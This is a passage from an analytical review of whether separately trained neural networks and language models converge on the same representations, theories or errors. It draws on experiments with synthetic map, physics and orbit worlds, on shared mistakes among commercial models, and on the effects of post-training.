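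Models trained on two tasks were much more alike than models trained on one. CKA was above 0.84 between every two task combinations in the main comparison, including those with no task in common. With one seed, Park also trained models on all 21 pairs of tasks and all 35 sets of three, then compared only models that had no task in common. Average CKA levelled off at about 0.85 in layers 4 to 6 for two and three tasks, but was still rising in layer 3. Models trained on the same two tasks with different seeds had a CKA of at least 0.89, so extra tasks also reduced the effect of the seed.

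The table suggests why a second task might help. A model that answers only "inside" questions can use a map stretched to twice its width. If it must also answer distance questions, it needs either an unstretched map or extra calculation to undo the stretch. By this reasoning, distance questions alone should produce one of the most consistent maps, but Park found that the distance models resembled the others least. How a network learns to calculate each kind of answer must therefore matter too.

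### Other explanations for the similarity

Chance can't explain a CKA of 0.85. Park compared 256 activations per city across roughly 4,500 cities, and unrelated random activations of that size would score about 0.05. The models that failed to learn the crossing task serve as an accidental control, because they had the same architecture and processed the same city codes, but their CKA with the other models was near zero. High similarity therefore depends on successful learning, though a learner bias that develops during training could still contribute.

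The amount of data is harder to rule out. Each task had a million different questions, and every training run processed 42 million lines of text, so a single-task model saw each question 42 times, while a two-task model saw each of its two million questions 21 times. Park argues that the variety of tasks drives the convergence, because the single-task models also answered accurately and their representations had settled after about 15% of training. That makes poor training an unlikely explanation, but a model can answer accurately even if the arrangement of its representations depends on which questions were in its sample. Training single-task models on two or three million different questions would directly test whether the number of questions matters.

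Park describes the results as partial evidence for the multitask mechanism. The experiment varied the tasks and the seeds but not the architecture, and did not compare separate samples of questions from the same task.

### Adding cities to a trained model

Models with similar maps may still learn new facts differently. Park trained the seven-task model further on 100,000 questions of one kind about "Atlantis", a group of 100 invented cities in the Atlantic, and mixed in some of its old questions to prevent forgetting. If every task used the same map, learning the new cities' positions from one kind of question should have let the model answer the other kinds. Training on angle questions helped considerably with the other tasks, but after training on distance questions, the model could answer only distance questions about the new cities.

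Training on distance questions also interfered with learning from other questions. Park expected a model trained on two kinds of question to do as well on each task as the better of two models trained on one kind each. Among the 21 possible pairs, those that included distance did worse than this. When training included distance, linear probes fitted to the original cities misplaced the Atlantis cities by nearly ten times as much as when it did not. Atlantis's unusual location did not cause this, because a model that had Atlantis in its data from the start placed it as accurately as any other region. A model with about four times as many parameters had the same difficulty.

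Park suggests that training on distances stores new cities in directions of the activation space that the other tasks don't use. These directions might barely affect CKA, so two models with a CKA of 0.85 could still disagree about a new city after learning about it from different questions. Park has not established this mechanism, and reports a correlation between how unusual a task's representation is and how poorly the task transfers.

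### Why harder tasks might leave fewer solutions

*Contravariance Theory* (Yamins and Nayebi, 2026) gives a mathematical version of the idea that demanding tasks force networks to be alike. It covers networks whose units add up weighted inputs and pass the result on only if it is positive, so each unit's response has a kink at zero. No combination of rotating, stretching and shifting the activations can remove a kink that affects the next layer. If such a transformation matches two networks both before and after negative results are set to zero, the units whose kinks affect the next layer must match one to one, apart from their scale.

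Suppose a layer has $d$ units, and no network of this design can solve the task unless at least $m$ of them use their kinks. Then at least a fraction $m/d$ of one network's units must have counterparts in the other. For example, if the task needs 96 of 128 units, at least 75% must match. In this theory, a harder task is one with a larger $m$.

Yamins and Nayebi also proved that a match in a late layer generally implies matches in the earlier ones. The theorem applies only to networks without redundant units, and it excludes exceptional weights that a random draw would almost never produce. Training doesn't draw weights at random, so it is still unknown whether trained networks meet these conditions.

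Both theorems assume that the two networks already match somewhere. For networks that solve the same task, the shared outputs are a natural place to start, but Park's models with no task in common lack this starting point. Yamins and Nayebi make the same distinction and say that the evidence for convergence across different tasks is still mostly experimental. Their work does suggest one reason Park's single-task models could have CKA scores as low as 0.48 even though probes could read the map in each of them. CKA changes if a network holds several copies of a unit, even when the information is the same.

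*Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks* reports that recurrent networks, which process a sequence by updating an internal state, can perform similarly on a task but have strikingly different internal solutions. The paper covers 3,400 networks trained on four tasks. According to Yamins and Nayebi's summary, harder tasks made the networks' activity more alike across seeds but their weights more different.

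Ordinary training may also make a task seem to have fewer solutions than it does. In *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025), researchers penalised each new network if a linear formula could predict its activity from that of earlier networks. The new networks still solved the tasks, but with different internal geometry, and some did better in difficult conditions unlike those in training. The usual similarity between such networks must therefore come partly from the training method. The same penalty would be a good way to test Park's result. If few maps work for two geometric tasks at once, a model pushed away from the usual map should become less accurate.

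### Theories of moving bodies

Fu, Liu and Tegmark (2025) asked in *Do Two AI Scientists Agree?* whether networks trained on simulated mechanics learn the same theory. Their networks receive an object's position $x$ and velocity $y$ and predict its acceleration. For each physical system, such as a weight on a spring or a pendulum, a small network computes a single number $S(x,y)$. A final layer, shared by all the systems, then predicts the acceleration as a weighted sum of 172 terms.

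Each term starts from one of four quantities: $x$, $y$, and the rates $S_x$ and $S_y$ at which $S$ changes with $x$ and $y$. The term is either that quantity alone or that quantity multiplied by one or two of six factors, which are the second derivatives $S_{xx}$, $S_{yy}$ and $S_{xy}$ and their inverses. This gives $4 + 4\times6 + 4\times36 = 172$ terms. A network's theory consists of its functions $S$ and its weights on the terms.

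Physicists have two standard formulations that fit this scheme. Let $T$ be an object's kinetic energy, due to its motion, and $V$ its potential energy, due to its position. The Hamiltonian formulation uses their sum and the Lagrangian uses their difference:

$$\text{Hamiltonian: } S=T+V,\quad \dot y=-S_x \qquad\qquad \text{Lagrangian: } S=T-V,\quad \dot y=S_{yy}^{-1}\,(S_x-S_{xy}\,y).$$

Here $\dot y$ is the acceleration. For a weight on a spring, with all constants set to 1, $T=\tfrac12y^2$ and $V=\tfrac12x^2$. In the Hamiltonian version $S_x=x$, so the acceleration is $-x$. In the Lagrangian version $S_x=-x$, $S_{yy}=1$ and $S_{xy}=0$, so the acceleration is again $-x$. Because both formulations give the same acceleration, no measurement of the spring's motion could show which one a network uses.

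A network trained only on the spring was even less constrained. It predicted the motion accurately but spread its weight over 42 significant terms, when the single term $-x$ would have been enough. If $S$ contains only squares and products of $x$ and $y$, its second derivatives are constants. Terms such as $S_{xx}x$ and $S_{yy}^{-1}x$ are then multiples of $x$, so many different combinations of them give $-x$.

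Fu and colleagues then added a pendulum, an object moving under gravity, and a spring whose weight moves at close to the speed of light. In one network they examined closely, the number of significant terms fell from 20 to 6 for the original spring, from 12 to 7 for the pendulum and from 10 to 5 for gravity. They also trained networks with 1,000 seeds on up to six systems. The average number of terms fell with each added system but stayed above six.

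Extra training may explain some of this fall. Each new system brought another 10,000 training steps, and the training method penalised large weights, which encourages a network to drop terms. But when the network had only the spring to learn, the count levelled off at 42, so extra training alone probably wouldn't have reduced it to six. Two networks could also end up with different theories if they learned the same systems in a different order. Networks that began with the spring relied heavily on terms containing $x$, while those that began with harder systems relied more on $S_x$ and $y$.

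### Do the networks agree on a theory?

To measure agreement, Fu and colleagues trained networks on each of four systems separately, using 50 random seeds per system. They multiplied each of a network's 172 terms by its weight and found the main pattern in how these contributions varied together (the first principal component). This pattern accounted for more than 80% of the variation for 75% to 96% of seeds, depending on the system. The patterns were mostly strongly correlated across networks, and the researchers concluded that the networks had learned the same underlying theory.

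However, an appendix notes that this main pattern corresponds mostly to the true acceleration. The contributions in every accurate network add up to the acceleration, so the correlations may show little more than that all the networks predict well. The weights on individual terms differed greatly between seeds. (A few correlations were close to −1, but the sign of a principal component is arbitrary, so these don't indicate disagreement.)

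A separate test looked at $S$ itself. Fu and colleagues fitted it with a combination $c_1T+c_2V$, and classified a network as Hamiltonian if the two coefficients had the same sign and Lagrangian if they had opposite signs. More than 90% of networks trained only on the simplest systems were Hamiltonian. As the harder systems were added, the networks switched to the Lagrangian form. The researchers also tried to convert the networks' weighted terms into those of each formulation. The table gives the average fit for accurate networks, measured by $R^2$, which is 1 for a perfect fit:

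| System | Lagrangian | Hamiltonian |
|---|---|---|
| Spring near the speed of light | 0.9999 | 0.9995 |
| First invented system | 0.9835 | 0.8205 |
| Second invented system | 0.9306 | 0.8734 |
| Double pendulum | 0.9712 | 0.7317 |

The Lagrangian fits better every time, although the difference is tiny for the spring. Converting into two randomly chosen terms usually failed, so having 172 terms to combine doesn't by itself explain the good fits.

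But the experimental setup favoured the Lagrangian. With the speed of light set to 1, the true acceleration of the fast spring is $-x(1-y^2)^{3/2}$. Its energy is $(1-y^2)^{-1/2}+\tfrac12x^2$, so the Hamiltonian formula $-S_x$ gives $-x$. At 60% of the speed of light, that is almost twice the true acceleration. The Hamiltonian formulation works when given the object's momentum, but the networks received its velocity, which the Lagrangian formula uses. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that their coordinates prevent an accurate Hamiltonian account, and that the switch is therefore not very surprising. Since every seed used the same coordinates, the networks' agreement on the Lagrangian is weak evidence that the physics requires it.

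They also suggest that no third description exists among the 172 terms. In one dimension, however, there is always another if $S$ doesn't have to be an energy. For any acceleration $a(x,y)$, a network can choose

$$S=-\int a(x,y)\,dx,$$

which makes the single term $-S_x$ exactly right. For the fast spring, $S=\tfrac12x^2(1-y^2)^{3/2}$ would do. Each system has its own $S$, so this one term could predict all six one-dimensional systems. If the networks nevertheless settled near the Lagrangian, something in their design or training must have favoured it over this alternative.

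The experiment varied only the seed in its main comparisons. All the networks learned the same systems, whereas Park compared models with no task in common. A closer equivalent would be to train one group of networks on springs and another on gravity, then compare the weights in their final layers.

### Orbits without Newton's law

A model can also predict accurately without having learned a general theory. In the study that found five architectures confusing Othello boards, Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems, in which every orbit followed Newton's law of gravity. The model predicted the planets' positions in new solar systems with an $R^2$ above 0.9999.

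To test whether the model had learned Newton's law of gravitation, the researchers trained it further to predict the force on each planet. They supplied the true forces at 1% of the positions in our solar system, and the model's predictions for the rest were poor. They then trained it on the strength of the force in thousands of other systems, and used a program to search for a formula that fitted the model's predictions. Under Newton's law, the force is proportional to $m_1m_2/r^2$, where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses of the two bodies and $r$ is the distance between them. For five samples of solar systems, the search produced five different formulas, none of them close to Newton's. One was $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, which doesn't depend on distance.

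The same search recovered Newton's law from the predictions of a simpler learner that had the true masses, positions and velocities, so the search method wasn't the problem. Missing information about mass doesn't explain the result either. A planet's mass doesn't affect its own orbit in these simulations, so the researchers gave the model two true force values from each test system to compensate. The five formulas may still reflect accidents of each sample, picked up by a program looking for a short formula in poor predictions, rather than five laws the model learned. The results show that the model's force predictions follow no single simple law.

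The model didn't need Newton's law to predict orbits. Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses decades before Newton explained them by a force, and anyone who knows a planet's path and its speed along that path can predict where it will go. Vafa and colleagues connect their findings to model multiplicity, where many models can predict the same data equally well. They did not compare separately trained orbit models, so it is unknown whether two of them would make the same mistakes about the force.

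### Kepler's ellipses or Newton's force

In a reply, *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) attribute the failure partly to how the model received positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each interval its own token, so before training the tokens for neighbouring intervals were as unrelated as those for distant ones. After training, a linear probe recovered the coordinates from the model's tokens with an $R^2$ of only 0.86. Such imprecise coordinates would make it hard for the model to calculate distances, let alone a force that depends on them.

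They therefore trained new models on continuous coordinates, adding noise to the input positions so that the models learned to cope with small errors. This improved the predictions, but which theory a model learned depended on how many earlier positions it could use. The table shows how well linear probes could read the quantities that belong to each theory:

| Positions available to the model | Force ($R^2$) | Shape of the ellipse ($R^2$) |
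|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

Newton's laws suggest why two positions favour the force. If $r_t$ is a planet's position at step $t$, $a_t$ its acceleration and $\Delta t$ the time between steps, then

$$r_{t+1}\approx 2r_t-r_{t-1}+a_t(\Delta t)^2.$$

A model given only the last two positions can calculate the first part by simple arithmetic, but it has to work out the acceleration, which is proportional to the force. A model given 100 positions can fit an ellipse and continue along it. The ellipse-based models were more accurate over long periods because noise in a few positions affected them less. Anyone who chose between the models by how accurate their predictions were would have picked the ones that represented the force less precisely.

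Liu and colleagues don't report how closely models with different seeds agree. But if their results hold across seeds, models given 100 positions should agree on ellipses, and models given two should agree on forces. Both groups would be accurate, but a design decision, the number of positions, would determine which theory they agreed on. Comparing their predictions with the exact predictor's wouldn't reveal this, because both theories are correct for a single planet orbiting a fixed sun.

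The reply does not fully answer the original criticism. Liu and colleagues tested whether a probe could read the force, while Vafa and colleagues tested whether a model could apply it to a new task. The new world was also simpler because all its suns had the same mass, so a planet's position was enough to determine its acceleration. In the original simulations the sun's mass varied, and a model would need at least three positions to infer it.

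An experimenter could tell the two kinds of model apart by their predictions if a collision knocked a planet onto a new orbit around the same sun. Once two new positions were available, a model that calculates the force from them should predict the new orbit correctly. A model that fits one ellipse to the last 100 positions would predict it incorrectly, because most of those positions would still be from the old orbit.

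## Applying the results to models trained on human text

In all these experiments, researchers wrote the process that generated the data. Human text comes from people who copy one another, share misconceptions and describe a changing world, often by rules nobody can write down. These differences mostly make agreement between models weaker evidence of truth.

### What synthetic worlds lack

A program that generates Othello games draws each one afresh. Authors on the web copy, so one person's mistake can appear on many pages. Suppose an experimenter assigns every page at random to one of two training sets. A mistake on a single page can reach only one set, but if ten pages repeat it, the chance that it reaches both is $1-2(1/2)^{10}$, or 99.8%. Copying therefore turns a sampling quirk into something like a selection effect, and training models on separate pages no longer exposes it. This shifts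 the balance towards shared artefact, although people copy true statements too. The mechanism is still testable in real text. An experimenter could keep all pages that share a passage in the same training set, or plant false passages at several doses, as Wei and colleagues did with invented biographies, and check whether models trained on separate sets repeat them. (Grouping pages by shared passages would miss mistakes that authors repeat in their own words.)

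Many people also make the same mistake without copying one another, for example because of a misleading name or a popular film. Such mistakes resemble Krestnikov's false rule more than random errors, and models showed little or no preference for the truth over that rule, or over consistent alterations to Wikipedia paragraphs. This again favours shared artefact. However, human text usually also contains passages that conflict with a popular falsehood, whereas nothing else in Krestnikov's corpora counted against the false rule. Researchers could look for this effect in large models by testing whether the models' wrong answers match common misconceptions more often than equally plausible errors that nobody believes.

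Unlike the invented people in the table, real people change employers. Pages naming the old employer may outnumber pages naming the new one for years, so models can agree on an outdated answer. Changing facts can also make disagreement look worse than it is, since models whose training data end in different years may each be right about their own period. An experimenter could give some of the invented people a new employer, write nine biographies naming the old employer for every one naming the new, and test whether models trained on them prefer the old answer. The experimenter could then look for the same preference in large models.

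Nobody can write down the exact predictor for English or the rules for a good essay. This limits what researchers can measure, though it needn't change what models learn. Researchers often have to score models against human judgements, so models that share the judges' misconceptions score well, and their agreement looks more accurate than it is. An average score can also hide where models agree. Fehlauer and colleagues found that models with different seeds converged faster and more reliably on common words and function words, such as "the", than on rare words and content words. Models probably converge less reliably on names and dates, which carry much of the factual content. Researchers can start with the parts of human text that have exact answers, such as arithmetic and the names in a public register.

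Some evidence suggests that findings from small worlds carry over to models trained on human text. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, trained chess models on human games and then on puzzles. A model's loss on human games predicted how well it solved puzzles after the second stage, and a similar pattern appeared in a language model trained on mathematical text. Zucchet and colleagues cite earlier work in which small models trained on invented biographies stored and used facts much as large language models do. These results are a reason to look for the same mechanisms in large models, but they don't show that the mechanisms are there, because neither result concerns agreement between models.

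### Mistakes that commercial models share

In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) gave about 40,000 programming questions to each of five models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, then checked every software package they named against the two main public registers. All five models named the same 104 nonexistent packages. They could not have converged on the truth in these cases, so the matches must come from something else, such as shared text or similar guesses about how programmers name packages. Most invented names may still be unique to one model, since in an earlier study that Churilov cites, 81% of them came from only one of 16 models.

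Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven developers, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. For each of 1,000 pairs of sentences, the models decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391. A standard formula converts this into the number of independent voters that would be equally informative:

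$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{9}{1+(9-1)\times 0.391} \approx 2.2.$$

The majority vote of the nine models was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single model 71.8%. All nine models were right on 290 items, and all nine were wrong on 51. If their errors were independent, we would expect all nine to be wrong on less than one item. The models were unanimous on 319 items, so on 29 of the 51 they all chose the same wrong answer. Each item had two wrong options, and nine models choosing between them at random would all match once in 256 cases on average.

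Some of these errors may be defensible, because the answer key was the majority vote of 100 people and Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagreed. On the items that all nine models got wrong, about half of their answers were "contradiction", although that was the right answer for only 16.5% of all items. The models may have applied that label more broadly than the human judges did, which would be one shared bias rather than 51 separate misunderstandings.

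Correlated errors are harder to interpret when the outcome is uncertain. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. But two forecasters who knew the true probabilities would have perfectly correlated errors. If they gave an event a 30% chance and it happened, both would be wrong by 70 percentage points. Without an exact predictor to compare the models with, we can't tell how much of the correlation comes from shared mistakes and how much from shared knowledge of the true probabilities.

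The amount of shared failure also depends on the kind of question. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026), which covers 67 models, found that every model failed on the same 5.2% of a set of open-ended mathematics problems, but that each of 130 science questions was answered correctly by at least one of 52 models. The science questions are multiple-choice with four options, so if all 52 models guessed at random, at least one would almost always be right. The science result is therefore weak evidence that the models have different weaknesses.

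Choosing models from different families reduced shared errors only slightly, if at all, when Gorbett and colleagues trained probes on 15 openly available models to judge whether claims were true. With one kind of probe, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another kind, that share rose slightly. The modest drop in correlation made little difference because the share also depended heavily on the individual error rates.

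### Similarity scores and model size

Claims that models share representations depend on similarity scores that can rise with model size even when the models share nothing. Gröger and colleagues compared 204 pairs of vision and language models on the 1,024 captioned pictures that Huh and colleagues had used. The widest model had eight activations for every picture, a ratio at which the similarity score CKA can be high by chance.

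After calibration against shuffled pictures, the correlation between CKA and the language models' ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for nearest-neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. EPFL's news article *Do AI systems learn the same view of the world?* (2026) took this to suggest that models do not converge on one universal representation in the way many researchers had imagined. The research paper more cautiously describes its own hypothesis, that models share local neighbourhoods, as a refinement of the Platonic hypothesis.

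Even the loss of the global trend may partly come from the correction. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) points out that Gröger and colleagues calibrated the highest score across all layers, and that the chance level of this maximum grows as representations use more dimensions. In one family of language models, the calibration turned a rising trend with size (0.68) into a falling one (−0.85), and Shi and colleagues could predict the drop from each model's own activations. When they calibrated scores at a fixed layer, either the middle or the last, the trend still rose. They conclude that global convergence "remains open", which seems right.

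The neighbour result has a different weakness, which is that it can depend on the size of the collection searched. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) kept the 1,024 pictures as queries but searched for neighbours in much larger collections. For one vision model and one language model, the overlap among ten neighbours fell from 0.135 in the original collection to 0.008 among 15 million items. In a small collection, two models may pick the same neighbour because nothing closer is available. In a large one, the vision model might match a photograph of a car to another car in the same pose, while the language model matches the photograph's caption to one about the same make. Pairs of vision models did not show this drop.

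Shi and colleagues attribute at least part of the fall to keeping the number of neighbours fixed. When Koepke and colleagues kept the number of neighbours at 1% of the collection's size as the collection grew, the overlap stayed stable. Both groups' results are consistent with models agreeing on broad categories but arranging the members of each category differently.

Low similarity scores can also understate how much models agree. *Platonic Representations under Lossy Observations* (2026) shows that language models differ in how consistently they represent different captions of the same scene, and that this consistency changes with model size. The inconsistency adds noise, which lowers the measured similarity. Correcting for it changed the ranking of models and the interpretation of the trend with size.

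### Training after pretraining

The experiments with games, grammars and biographies mostly stop after pretraining, in which a model learns to predict its data. Developers usually train language models further, using example requests and answers (instruction tuning), pairs of better and worse answers (preference training), and rewards for the model's own answers (reinforcement learning).

Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, followed models from two families through these stages, sampling 50 answers to each of 100 open-ended requests. A model's answers to the same request were already very similar after instruction tuning, and the later stages made them only slightly more so. The researchers then tuned a pretrained model on about 1,000 examples, including a few metaphors but none about time. It still came to prefer one metaphor for time, a river. When they added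 one example that compared time to a sandwich, the model did not learn the comparison and still used the river in 48% of its answers. Repeating such an unlikely comparison five to seven times could teach it to the model. They conclude that tuning mostly reveals and amplifies preferences from pretraining.

*The Alignment Tax* (2026) places the cause in the tuning that follows pretraining. Ten answers from a pretrained model fell into 9.26 groups on average, and ten from its tuned version fell into 3.58. But the grouping relied on shared pairs of words, so it may have counted different wordings of one idea as separate answers. The two findings are compatible. Suppose two pretrained models each answer "a river" 40% of the time and spread the rest evenly over the same 20 alternatives. They will match about 18% of the time. If tuning makes both say "a river" 90% of the time, they will match at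 least 81% of the time without having learned anything new in common.

This sharpening can strengthen wrong answers too. In Shen and colleagues' chess models, reinforcement learning mostly strengthened correct moves on easy puzzles. On hard puzzles it sometimes brought out correct moves that had been very unlikely, but it also reinforced wrong moves that the model already preferred. If two models preferred the same wrong move before reinforcement learning, they would probably agree on it more strongly afterward. Shen and colleagues studied how individual models changed and did not compare moves between separate runs.

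Other experiments come close to the missing comparison. *Echo Chamber* (2025) describes models pretrained from scratch on known mixtures of mathematical data. Reinforcement learning quickly made each model write almost exclusively in the format of one source. In *Better World Models Can Lead to Better Post-Training Performance*, Gupta, Leslie and colleagues (2025) trained models to solve Rubik's Cubes and then used reinforcement learning. They ran five seeds for each main set-up but report averages over the seeds. If they kept the five models, they could check whether the models fail on the same cubes without any new training.

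*How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) controlled the mixture of opinions in the later training data. The study used survey questions on which two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, gave different majority answers, and varied each group's share of the training answers from 0% to 100%. On reworded versions of the training questions, all three pretrained models favoured the majority side by more than its share, though less so when reinforcement learning came last. With a 70% majority, two models that independently reproduced the mixture would choose the same side 58% of the time, while two that always chose the majority side would always agree. The study measured the models' agreement with the two groups of people, and opinions have no right answer to compare with.

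No published experiment with a game, a grammar or a set of biographies seems to compare the answers of several runs after preference training or reinforcement learning. The synthetic tests therefore help explain agreement that comes from pretraining, but not agreement that comes from later training.

### Judging a claim that agreement shows truth

Four checks cover most of what the synthetic experiments can contribute:

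1. Find out which data the models shared, including copied text and answers from a common teacher model. Liu, Xu and colleagues found that a model's political leanings passed to models trained on its answers to unrelated tasks. Different developers are no guarantee of independence. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and one from the company Writer chose the same wrong option on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, with no publicly stated link between them.
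2. Ask what score the models would have reached without learning anything in common. For representations, this means shuffled inputs and untrained networks. For answers, it means allowing for accuracy, hard questions and favourite options.
3. Check whether anyone counted shared errors against an answer key that doesn't come from the models or from people with the same misconceptions.
4. Find the synthetic experiment that most resembles the claim, and note which causes of agreement it could rule out.

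Huh and colleagues claim that vision and language models are converging on a shared model of reality. The two kinds of model have few training examples in common, but people on the web supplied both the pictures and the text. CLIP, one of the vision families, trained on pictures together with their captions, so its similarity to language models is weaker evidence for the claim than the similarity of models trained on pictures alone.

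The chance baseline is less of a problem. Two unrelated models would share about 1% of each picture's ten nearest neighbours among 1,024 pictures, far below the best score of 16%, and the trend in neighbour overlap remains after calibration. In larger collections, however, the models share only broad categories.

Nobody counted shared errors, because there is no known correct arrangement of the pictures. If both models grouped whales with fish, that shared error would raise their agreement score.

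The closest synthetic match is Park's map, where models trained on different questions about the same cities developed similar representations. This shows that models can become similar by learning about the same world, even without sharing training examples. But Park chose the questions, whereas photographers and writers choose their own subjects, often the same ones. The evidence therefore supports convergence on broad categories of what people record, but convergence on reality itself remains an assumption. A closer test would train models on two kinds of question about a map world, both mostly mentioning the same few famous cities, and check whether the models misplace the rarely mentioned cities in the same way.
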